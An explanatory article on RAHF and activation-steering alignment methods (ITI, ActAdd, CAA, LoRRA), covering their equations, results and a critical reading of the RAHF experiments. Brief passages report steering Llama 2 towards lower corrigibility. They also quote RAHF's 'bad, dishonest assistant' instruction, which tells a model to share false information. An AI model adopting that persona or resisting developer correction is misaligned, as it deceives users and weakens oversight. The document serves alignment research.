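# RAHF and representation engineering: from steering activations to training weights

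## How adding vectors to activations steers a language model

Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF) is a method for aligning language models. It uses people's judgements of which answers are better to change a model's internal activations, and thereby its responses. Wenhao Liu, Xiaohua Wang and eight colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai introduced it in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, published in December 2023 and presented at the ACL conference in 2024. They asked whether an algorithm lighter than reinforcement learning could learn from human preference data without a separate reward model, and without absorbing the noise and wrong labels in such data. RAHF draws on representation engineering (RepE), a 2023 programme for reading and controlling concepts through activations, and on LoRRA, RepE's method for training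 a model to produce steered activations by itself. Both grew out of the simpler technique of adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs.

### Activations, weights and preference data

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation or hidden state. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every layer reads a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Part of this result comes from the layer's attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

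A language model's activations change with every text, while its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed. Most alignment methods change the weights, and many of them learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same query, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. RLHF-PPO (reinforcement learning from human feedback with proximal policy optimisation) trains a reward model on these pairs and then optimises the language model against its scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Liu and colleagues criticise reinforcement learning for its instability and the computation it requires, and direct training for exposing the model to every wrong label in the data.

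LoRA trains a model without updating all its weights. It trains a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix. Test-time steering adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations as the model generates text, without changing any weights.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found such vectors by gradient descent. They froze a small GPT-2 model, chose a target sentence, and adjusted a random vector until adding it to the activations made that sentence as probable as possible. This recovered the sentence almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle of the network (layer 6 or 7 of 12), but mostly failed at the embedding layer or just before the output. Each sentence needed its own optimisation, but the difference between the mean vectors of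 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences could flip the sentiment of other sentences.

### Inference-time intervention

In June 2023, inference-time intervention (ITI) replaced the search with labelled examples. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted more truthful answers from LLaMA-7B and from models fine-tuned on it. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, which they turned into 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. The procedure has five steps:

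1. Run each pair through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train one linear probe per head, a classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of the head's output whether the answer is true. Many heads do no better than chance. The best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3% on held-out pairs.
3. Rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the top K.
4. For each of these heads, take the vector from the mean output on false answers to the mean output on true answers. This is the truthful direction, θ. Measure the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.
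5. During generation, shift each chosen head's output by α standard deviations along θ, and do so again for every new token.

In symbols, the attention part of a layer now turns the residual stream x into

$$x' = x + \sum_{h} Q_h\,(z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h)$$

Here z_h is the output of head h, and the matrix Q_h maps it from the head's smaller space back into the stream. For heads outside the top K, θ is zero. The number α is the intervention strength. The added term is constant, so one can also fold it into the layer's bias terms.

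Steering raised the true-and-informative score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. That score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. But steering also raised cross-entropy, the model's average prediction error on ordinary web text, from 2.56 to 2.92, and the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token predictions from 0 to 0.61. Li and colleagues call this relatively low. Assuming natural logarithms, though, the rise in cross-entropy means that the steered model gives the actual next token about 30% less probability on (geometric) average, which is not negligible.

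The headline score also makes the method look a little better than it is. Alpaca's multiple-choice accuracy, which measures only how often the truthful answer ranks first, rose from 27.8% to 31.9%. On plain LLaMA-7B, ITI reached 43.5% on the true-and-informative score with 5% of the questions to learn from, while putting worked examples in the prompt reached 49.5% and doing both reached 51.4%. The gains transferred somewhat beyond TruthfulQA, as the same directions raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

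ITI, which made this kind of steering popular, uses probes to choose the heads but shifts their activations along the difference of means. Li and colleagues also tried shifting along the probe's weights, but this barely helped. On LLaMA-7B it scored 34.8%, compared with 30.5% for no intervention, 31.2% for a random direction and 42.3% for the difference of means. The direction a classifier learned for telling true from false was therefore a poor one to steer along.

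### Activation addition and averaging over pairs

Activation addition (ActAdd), from August 2023, needs no labelled dataset and no probes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, start with two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run each through the model, and record the activations entering a chosen layer l. Subtracting one set from the other gives the steering vector. When a user's prompt comes in, they add the scaled difference at the same layer, starting from the first token, and let the model carry on:

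$$h^l \leftarrow h^l + \alpha\,(h^l_{+} - h^l_{-})$$

Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mention wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. A later revision of the paper added newer models and harder tasks, where the effects are smaller and the loss of fluency is easier to see. On Meta's OPT model, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. On LLaMA-3, it raised the success rate for continuing a negative film review in a positive tone from 42% to 67%, but more than doubled disfluency.

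A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with love or hate: word frequency, spelling, whatever else the two words bring along. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) deals with this by averaging. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, whose first author appears as Rimsky in the conference version, wrote each pair as one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. They took the activations at the answer letter and averaged the differences over the dataset D:

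$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D}\left[a_l(p,c_p) - a_l(p,c_n)\right]$$

Here p is the question, c_p and c_n are the two answers, and a_l is the activation at layer l. Averaging tends to cancel differences peculiar to one question, leaving what the pairs have in common. Steering then adds v, times a multiplier, to the activations at every token after the user's prompt.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Corrigibility here means consenting to changes that the developers want to make. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Panickssery and colleagues had to keep the multipliers small because larger ones degraded the text.

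### Where a fixed vector breaks

All these methods let the user choose the steering strength, and stronger steering does not always give better results. When Li and colleagues increased the strength, α, on LLaMA-7B, the true-and-informative score rose and then fell. Part of the reason is specific to truthfulness, since stronger steering produces more answers of "I have no comment", which are true but uninformative.

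*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gave a more general account by analysing difference-of-means steering in a simplified model where each concept is a separate set of tokens. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, which leaves a useful range in which the concept dominates and the output is still varied. Past that range, probability concentrates on a few tokens. One of the 2022 GPT-2 examples, in which a restaurant review steered too strongly repeats "bitter taste", looks much like this. The position of the peak depends on the context, so no single α suits every prompt. Real concepts are not cleanly separated sets of tokens, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues also checked their predictions on eleven language models.

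The direction can also be wrong. ITI's weak result with probe weights was an early hint of this, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested it systematically in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They built a continuous range of directions between a classifier-like probe and the plain difference of means, and compared them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. There is a geometric reason to expect this, because a good probe discounts directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, which tilts it away from the line that joins the two class means.

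*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separates real from invented entities without error from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it barely changes whether the model makes things up about them. Steering along a detection direction even made fabrication worse, apparently because it strengthened a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the answer.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports difference-of-means vectors that detect a concept well but, when added, reliably push the model away from that concept. One head in Qwen 2.5 14B identifies wealth-seeking answers almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), yet adding more of its vector makes the answers less wealth-seeking. Torop and colleagues searched for such vectors and kept the three strongest for each model and concept,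 so their results show that these vectors exist across three models and five concepts but give little evidence of how common they are. They also ran ITI as usual, except that they flipped the sign for any head whose vector weakened the concept's signal in later heads. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, so ordinary ITI had evidently been pushing some of its chosen heads in the wrong direction.

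In CAA, averaging cannot cancel out the answer letter if the target answer always has the same one. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, extracted vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. Before the change, the shift towards the target measured 4.63 on their log-likelihood scale. With A as expected, B as taboo and C as normal, the shift towards the old letter was still 3.00, while the shift towards the intended meaning was −0.33, so the vector had mostly captured the letter. On another dataset of moral judgements, Social Chemistry 101, the effect followed the meaning. A good multiple-choice score under the original lettering therefore doesn't show whether a vector captured the letter or the meaning.

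*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to predict, with little compute, whether a vector will work. The check applies the model's own output matrix to the activations at an intermediate layer and tests whether the right answer already ranks first. Across 24 two-way concepts and five models, the best score on this check correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could move the answer. Steering worked well for continents but not for whether a number is odd or even. The results are also evidence against the habit of steering at the middle layer. For factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover the answers at that layer, but the output matrix could not, and adding a vector had no effect. Billa tested only one-token answers, so it is unclear how well the check predicts steering of whole responses.

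*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets of behaviours closer to the aims of alignment. CAA worked well when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed the same way and the two classes separated cleanly along the steering vector. When the differences pointed in many directions, their average represented few of them, and steering moved the model the wrong way on more of the test questions. Rewriting the prompts did not help, as seven prompt formats gave noticeably different vectors with similar performance. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too crude an approximation for some behaviours. Human preference may have the same problem, since what makes one answer better than another changes from query to query, but the thesis does not test this.

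## How RAHF turns preference differences into trained weights

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) computed a new vector for each input instead of using a single fixed direction, then trained a model to produce the shifted activations by itself. RAHF keeps that training step almost unchanged but gets the vector from a different source.

### Reading vectors and contrast vectors

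Representation engineering studies a model from the top down. Its basic unit is the pattern of activations associated with a concept such as honesty, whereas much other interpretability work starts from single neurons and their circuits.

Zou and colleagues find a concept's pattern of activations by inserting texts into a template that asks the model to consider, for example, the amount of truthfulness in an answer, and recording the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they run the same statements under two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. In both cases they subtract the activations in pairs and take the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, as the reading vector. Finding it typically takes 5 to 128 examples, and labels matter only for deciding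 which end of the direction means "honest".

Once found, a reading vector is the same for every input, like the vectors of ActAdd and CAA. Zou and colleagues suspected that this limits how well it can control a model, so they also tried the contrast vector. Here they take the input that the model is working on, run it once with the prompt "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and subtract:

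$$v^c_l(x) = R(M, l, x^+) - R(M, l, x^-)$$

R(M, l, x) is the activation of model M at layer l for input x, and x⁺ and x⁻ are the same input under the two prompts. When steering several layers at once, a change at an early layer also changes the activations at later ones, so vectors computed in advance become out of date. Zou and colleagues therefore start at the earliest layer and shift each layer before computing the contrast vector for the next.

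They compared these methods on TruthfulQA's MC1 setting, in which the model has to give the one true answer a higher probability than any false one. The ActAdd variant in the table uses the difference between the two prompts' last-token activations, which worked better for them than the original version.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B (%) | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
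| ActAdd variant | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

On the 7B model, the fixed vectors raise accuracy by about three points and the contrast vector raises it by almost seventeen. Telling the model to be truthful did not raise accuracy, so the gain comes from the subtraction, not the prompt alone. The contrast vector needs more than three times the usual inference compute because every answer requires runs under both prompts as well as the steered run.

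### LoRRA trains an adapter to match steered activations

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) pays this cost once, during training. It computes contrast vectors for a set of training texts and trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce their effect. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a query and its answer from an ordinary instruction dataset and write them in three versions: neutral, with the positive prompt, and with the negative prompt.
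2. Run the frozen model on the positive and negative versions and subtract the activations at each target layer. This gives the contrast vector.
3. Run the frozen model on the neutral version and add α times the contrast vector to its activations. Optionally, add β times a fixed reading vector as well. The result is the target.
4. Run the model with its adapter on the neutral version and measure how far its activations are from the target, counting only the tokens of the answer.
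5. Adjust the adapter to reduce that distance.

The loss, summed over the target layers, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \left\| m\left( r_l^{\text{LoRA}} - \left[ r_l + \alpha v^c_l + \beta v^r_l \right] \right) \right\|_2$$

where r_l is the frozen model's activation on the neutral version, r_l^LoRA is the activation with the adapter, v^r is the reading vector, and m is a mask that hides everything before the answer. Because the loss measures the adapted model's actual activations at every target layer, it already includes whatever carries over from the layers below, and there is no need to work upwards layer by layer.

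After training, one can merge the adapter into the weights and drop the prompts. Unlike ITI's constant term, the shift can still vary with the input, because the adapter computes it from the activations it receives.

LoRRA is also quick to train. For the 7B model, Zou and colleagues attached rank-8 adapters to the attention query and value matrices at every second layer between 10 and 20, avoiding later layers because they were unstable. They set α to 5 and β to 0 and trained for 40 to 80 steps on batches of 16, using at most 1,280 examples. These came from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions with no truthfulness labels.

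On both models, LoRRA keeps about two thirds of the contrast vector's gain, so Zou and colleagues are a little generous in describing the two methods' performance as similar. LoRRA also works on more than truthfulness. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, it made the 7B model less power-seeking and less immoral. The power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and the immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while the game reward hardly changed (19.5 to 19.4).

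### Stage one: teaching a model the preferences

RAHF has three stages, and the last two closely follow LoRRA. The first addresses a limitation in how LoRRA obtains contrasting activations. Zou and colleagues ran their control experiments on chat models that had already gone through alignment training, and their prompts named concepts that such models had already learned. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without this training must be explicitly taught preferences before its activations differ clearly between preferred and dispreferred behaviour. Human preference is also broader than a single concept like honesty.

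The first version of the RAHF paper took its preference data from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, which people labelled. The final version used those dialogues only to prepare the base model, LLaMA-2 7B, and took its preference pairs from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). To build that dataset, Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. So in the final experiments, the "human feedback" in RAHF's name is a language model's estimate of human feedback. The estimate is decent but far from exact. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on these scores alone picked the response people preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

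Liu and colleagues split UltraFeedback, using one part to teach preferences and another to train the final adapter. They teach preferences in two alternative ways.

**RAHF-SCIT** (single-model contrastive instruction tuning) trains one model to behave well or badly depending on its instruction. Training pairs preferred responses with a positive instruction and dispreferred responses with a negative one. The positive instruction begins "You are a good, respectful and honest assistant" and then lists fourteen qualities, from helpful and truthful to interesting and role consistent. The negative instruction begins "You are a bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant" and reverses the list. If a question makes no sense, the good assistant should explain why, while the bad one should answer anyway and "share false information when necessary".

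The idea comes from hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR), which Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023). When a model gives a bad answer, HIR keeps the answer and rewrites the instruction to fit it, so the model can learn from failures as well as successes. On a puzzle about tracking five shuffled objects, HIR raised the accuracy of a small model, FLAN-T5-large, from 15.6% to 61.2%, while training only on the model's correct answers left it at 15.6%.

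For a response r to a query q under its matching instruction p, with p* as the opposite instruction, SCIT maximises

$$\sum_{(p,q,r)} \log \frac{\exp(P^+)}{\exp(P^+) + \exp(P^-)}, \qquad P^+ = \log \pi(r \mid p, q), \quad P^- = \log \pi(r \mid p^*, q)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the response. Liu and colleagues print P⁺ and P⁻ without the logarithms, but HIR includes them. The formula makes little sense without them, because the probability of a whole response is so close to zero that the fraction would always be about one half. With the logarithms, the fraction is the probability that the response came from p rather than p*, assuming both instructions were equally likely beforehand. The model learns to give each response a much higher probability under the instruction it belongs to than under the other.

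The equations and the appendix conflict on whether the loss included a supervised term. In the final version, the objective also contains log π(r | p, q), which directly raises the probability of each response under its own instruction. According to the appendix, however, SCIT used HIR's settings but omitted the supervised loss. This matters for anyone reproducing the method because, without the supervised term, training can succeed by making a response very improbable under the wrong instruction without making it any more probable under the right one.

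A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model then has to keep the text sensible, with a small listed coefficient of 0.001. Liu and colleagues say this penalty follows HIR, but Zhang and colleagues list not needing a KL penalty among HIR's advantages.

**RAHF-Dual** is simpler. It fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the preferred responses and another on the dispreferred responses, each time by ordinary supervised training:

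$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(q,\,r_h)} \log \pi_h(r_h \mid q; \theta), \qquad \max_{\theta} \sum_{(q,\,r_l)} \log \pi_l(r_l \mid q; \theta)$$

The preferred response is r_h and the dispreferred one r_l. Liu and colleagues nickname the resulting models the "good guy" and the "bad guy".

### Stage two: subtracting the activations

Liu and colleagues then run the same query and response under two conditions and subtract the activations, token by token, at each chosen layer. The result is the difference vector, RAHF's version of the contrast vector. For SCIT, the two conditions are the positive and negative instructions, given to the same model. For Dual, the preferred model gets the positive instruction and the dispreferred model gets the negative one, so the difference reflects both the instructions and the weights.

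When the same response is used on both sides of the subtraction, the words cancel out, and the remaining difference comes from the instruction or the model. This matters because an activation depends heavily on the token at its position and the tokens before it. If the preferred response were on one side and the dispreferred response on the other, the fifth word might be "Paris" in one and "sorry" in the other, and subtracting would mostly record the difference between those words. The two responses would usually differ in length as well.

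For Dual, Liu and colleagues use only the first 64 tokens of each response, because the instruction's influence fades as the response gets longer and including later tokens made performance worse. They don't apply this limit to SCIT, which uses up to 512 tokens. This is likely because SCIT compares a model with itself, so the difference it measures shrinks as the instruction's influence fades. Dual compares two models with different weights, so they still differ at token 300, but that difference may come mostly from things other than the instruction.

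### Stage three: training the adapter

The final model is the base model plus a LoRA adapter. The models from stage one only supply the difference vectors, and one can discard them afterwards. The adapter learns to move the base model's activations by α times the difference vector v:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Align}} = \left\| A_{\text{LoRA},\,l} - \left( A_{\text{base},\,l} + \alpha v_l \right) \right\|_2$$

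A_base and A_LoRA are the activations at layer l without and with the adapter. Liu and colleagues took the main settings from LoRRA, including rank 8, α = 5 and every second layer between 10 and 20, out of the 32 in LLaMA-2 7B. The length of training differs:

| Setting | RAHF-SCIT | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 500 | 2,500 |
| Batch size | 16 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000009 |
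| Response tokens used | up to 512 | first 64 |

An invented example with activations of only two numbers (the real ones have 4,096) shows the arithmetic. For one token at one layer, suppose that:

- the base model's activation is (1.0, 0.5);
- the activation under the preferred condition is (0.8, 0.9);
- the activation under the dispreferred condition is (0.6, 0.7).

The difference vector is (0.8, 0.9) − (0.6, 0.7) = (0.2, 0.2). With α = 5, the target is (1.0, 0.5) + 5 × (0.2, 0.2) = (2.0, 1.5). If the adapter produces (1.4, 1.1), it falls short by (0.6, 0.4), and the loss is √(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.72.

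Liu and colleagues call this loss a mean squared error, which would be 0.26 here, but the formula they print is the plain distance. Both are lowest at the same point, but a squared error corrects the adapter less strongly as it approaches the target, while a plain distance corrects it equally strongly throughout.

The example also shows that RAHF does not copy the preferred model. The first number is lower in the preferred model (0.8) than in the base model (1.0), yet the target raises it to 2.0. Both stage-one conditions lowered that number, perhaps because both involved training on the same kind of text. Subtraction removes this shared change and leaves only the difference between the conditions, and α = 5 then shifts the base model by five times that difference. For Dual, this relies on both models having started from the same base model, since the difference between two unrelated networks'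 activations would mean very little.

### What is new, and what it costs

RAHF's alignment loss is LoRRA's loss without the reading vector, which Zou and colleagues had already removed in their truthfulness experiments by setting β to 0. LoRRA also uses opposite instructions. Liu and colleagues changed the source of the difference. LoRRA computes it from the frozen model it will adapt, using prompts alone, while RAHF computes it from models first trained on preference labels.

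Stage one trains directly on preference pairs, using every label in its share of the data. This makes it harder to protect the model from wrong labels, which Liu and colleagues set out to do. The final adapter isn't trained on the labels, but if the stage-one models learn something false from them, the difference vector can pass it on to the adapter. Any protection would have to come from the subtraction, or from the adapter being too small to reproduce every detail.

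RAHF still counts as representation engineering, because *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) includes methods that change weights as well as activations. The paper lists needing few examples and no training among the usual advantages of such methods, but RAHF has neither advantage.

Liu and colleagues call RAHF computationally efficient, which is fair compared with RLHF-PPO. PPO has to train a value network (which estimates future reward) as well as the reward model, and generate new responses throughout training. RAHF uses only existing responses and ordinary supervised losses.

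RAHF compares less favorably with DPO, and with ActAdd, which involves no training. In the final version, stage one updates all the weights of one 7B model for SCIT, or two for Dual, over two passes through the data. The small adapter is trained afterward, and each of its training examples takes four runs: two for the difference vector, one for the base model and one for the adapted model. The DPO baseline in the same paper starts from Dual's preferred model and trains a single rank-16 adapter, so it doesn't need the dispreferred model.

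## What the RAHF experiments show

Liu and colleagues tested RAHF twice and got different results on how it compares with reinforcement learning. Between the first version of the paper (December 2023) and the final one (August 2024), they changed the starting model, the preference data and the tests. The evidence for RAHF is stronger in the final version.

### Results in the final version

Liu and colleagues trained the two RAHF variants and four baselines on UltraFeedback, starting each from LLaMA-2 7B tuned on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The baselines were DPO, RLHF-PPO, HIR (the relabelling method behind SCIT) and supervised training on the preferred responses alone.

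Two of the tests, AlpacaEval and the Open LLM Leaderboard, were run on every method. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and for each one GPT-4 decides whether the model's answer is better than that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The Open LLM Leaderboard combines six benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Average on six benchmarks (%) |
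|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 54.94 |
| Supervised, preferred responses | 73.48 | 55.94 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 55.39 |
| RLHF-PPO | 44.69 | 56.22 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 56.50 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 56.58 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 57.27 |

The two RAHF variants, SCIT and Dual, score highest on both tests, but DPO is close behind. With 805 questions, each of the top win rates has a standard error of a little over one point. SCIT's lead of 3.8 points over DPO is about twice the standard error of the difference, and Dual's lead of 3.3 points is slightly less than twice. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test questions. Retraining a method with a different random seed would add more variation, which can't be estimated from the table because it gives a single figure per method.

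On the six benchmarks, SCIT gains 2.33 points over the starting model, and about two thirds of that comes from TruthfulQA, where its score rises from 42.71 to 52.34. Supervised training and DPO also raise TruthfulQA a good deal, to 49.13 and 50.51, so much of the improvement seems to come from the UltraFeedback data and not from anything particular to RAHF. On GSM8K, the mathematics test, RLHF-PPO does best. (Two of the printed averages are slightly wrong. The individual scores average 56.14 for RLHF-PPO and 55.49 for HIR, which doesn't change the order.)

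The MT-Bench results are less favourable to RAHF. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades every answer out of ten. Averaged over both turns, Dual scores 5.736, DPO 5.678 and SCIT 5.506, so SCIT, the RAHF variant that leads on the other two tests, trails DPO here. Dual's lead over DPO is about nine points in total across 160 graded answers, which is too little to rank them.

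The paper also reports its MT-Bench results carelessly. According to the text, RAHF has the highest first-turn score in six of the eight categories, but it is first in four in the detailed scores. The paper prints a first-turn average of 6.013 for supervised training, but the eight category scores average 5.156.

Liu and colleagues attribute SCIT's advantage over Dual to Dual's use of two models, whose internal representations may have drifted apart during separate training. That is plausible, but Dual beats SCIT on MT-Bench, as it did in the first version, so it isn't clear that SCIT has an advantage.

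### What human judges preferred

Six volunteers each judged 100 dialogues, comparing responses from RAHF with those from the baselines. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons that RAHF won, tied and lost.

| Opponent | RAHF-SCIT (win / tie / loss) | RAHF-Dual (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41 / 38 / 21 | 35 / 43 / 22 |
| HIR | 79 / 19 / 2 | 74 / 21 / 5 |
| RLHF-PPO | 88 / 11 / 1 | 88 / 9 / 3 |

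The volunteers' judgements are the best evidence that RAHF beats DPO, because they don't depend on GPT-4, but the sample is small. If the 600 judgements were split evenly over the six comparisons, each row has 100 judgements per variant. With ties left out, chance would produce a split as uneven as SCIT's 41 to 21 less than 2% of the time, and one as uneven as Dual's 35 to 22 about 11% of the time.

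The human judgements matter more than usual because GPT-4, the judge in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, had also scored the training data. A method that closely fits GPT-4's ratings will do well on these tests even where those ratings differ from people's. This also applies to DPO and the other baselines, so the overlap doesn't by itself favour RAHF over them, but it makes a win rate of 87% weaker evidence of what people prefer.

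The developers of AlpacaEval caution on its leaderboard that GPT-4 may favour longer outputs. AlpacaEval 2.0 later added a length-controlled win rate to reduce this bias. That win rate correlates at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, according to *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024). Liu and colleagues used the original AlpacaEval and list win rates without average output lengths. Their printed examples give some cause for concern about length bias. When asked at what decibel level sound becomes harmful, the DPO model from the paper's first version answers in one sentence and Dual answers in three.

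More detail isn't always better, either. In one example from the final paper, the prompt is a request for a table of the planets and their dimensions, and SCIT's answer includes diameters, masses and distances from the Sun. Liu and colleagues praise the RAHF answers for "accurate, quantitative information". But SCIT's table lists Mars's diameter as 6,371 km, which is the Earth's radius, and Venus's distance from the Sun as 67.2 million km, which is roughly the right number in miles. A judge who doesn't check the figures could easily prefer that answer to a shorter one.

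### Does the preference training matter?

To test their claim that a model has to learn preferences first, Liu and colleagues ran LoRRA, which amounts to RAHF without the preference training. They also ran a variant, LoRRA-Pref, that learns only from the preferred responses.

| Method | MT-Bench, both turns |
|---|---|
| LoRRA | 4.407 |
| LoRRA-Pref | 5.219 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 5.506 |
| RAHF-Dual | 5.736 |

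LoRRA does much worse than either RAHF variant, as the claim predicts. However, training on the preferred responses alone achieves about three quarters of SCIT's gain over LoRRA and three fifths of Dual's. LoRRA never learns from UltraFeedback's preferences, so comparing it with RAHF mixes the effect of learning from good responses with the effect of contrasting good and bad ones. The contrast is what distinguishes RAHF, and it accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

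The supervised baseline offers a better test of the contrast, though Liu and colleagues don't present it that way. Training on preferred responses alone produces essentially the "good guy" of RAHF-Dual. This model wins 73.48% of the time on AlpacaEval, while the final Dual model wins 86.98%, so the subtraction and fivefold amplification must add something that imitating good responses doesn't. HIR and SCIT make a similar pair, since SCIT's first stage is close to HIR, and the gap there is even larger (61.81% for HIR against 87.44% for SCIT). The representation step therefore does seem to work, however one interprets the comparison with DPO.

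Liu and colleagues also plotted the last token's activation at layer 22, two layers above the highest one they had trained on, for the starting model, the good guy, the bad guy and the final Dual model. They used t-SNE, which maps points with thousands of dimensions onto two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. On this map, the final model lies in what they call an "even better direction" than the good guy. But t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve directions or long distances, so the direction from one cluster to another on the map need not match any direction in the model. A direct measurement in the original space, such as the cosine between the shifts from the starting model to the good guy and to the final model, would be more convincing.

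### Stronger intervention

That Liu and colleagues took the intervention strength, α = 5, from LoRRA counts slightly in their favour, because it means that they didn't choose the main setting by looking for the best score on their own tests. Doubling α had opposite effects on SCIT's two main results:

| α | Average on six benchmarks (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.27 | 87.44 |
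| 10 | 57.72 | 67.50 |

The likely reason is that five of the six benchmarks only test how the model ranks given answers by probability. A model can get better at ranking while its writing gets worse, and these benchmarks would not detect the decline. AlpacaEval does detect it because it uses whole responses. Training the shift into the weights evidently doesn't remove the damage caused by too large a multiplier in test-time steering.

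In the main results, SCIT's benchmark average is 0.77 points higher than DPO's, which is weak evidence of which model gives better answers. Changing α from 5 to 10 moves the average by 0.45 points, and the model with the best benchmark average in the paper has an AlpacaEval win rate 20 points lower than the standard SCIT model's.

### The first version ranked the methods differently

Liu and colleagues (December 2023) started with LLaMA-2 7B tuned on Alpaca and took their preference pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. To test each model, they used 200 prompts from those dialogues and asked GPT-4 whether the model's response was better than the one people had preferred.

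| Method | First version: GPT-4 win rate (%) | Final version: AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-PPO | 87.9 | 44.69 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.9 | 86.98 |
| LoRRA | 83.0 | – |
| RAHF-SCIT | 82.7 | 87.44 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 83.68 |

The two columns use different prompts and different opponents, so only the rankings within each column are meaningful. RLHF-PPO went from first place to last. In the first version, human judges also slightly favoured RLHF-PPO over RAHF, and Liu and colleagues claimed only results "comparable to RLHF".

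The first version's results give almost no support to the claim that a model must learn preferences first. LoRRA, which used no preference labels, scored 83.0%, compared with 82.7% for SCIT, a difference of less than one prompt in 200. Dual scored 3.9 points higher than LoRRA, but that is about one standard error with so few prompts. The ablation in the final version supports the claim fairly clearly.

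The starting model may explain this. Alpaca tuning teaches a model to follow varied instructions, so an Alpaca-tuned model might already respond strongly to being told to behave well or badly, while a model tuned on Helpful and Harmless dialogues might respond less. If so, the value of preference training depends on what the model learned earlier, which would be consistent with LoRRA's success on chat models. But the preference data and the tests changed along with the starting model, and no experiment separates the effects of the three.

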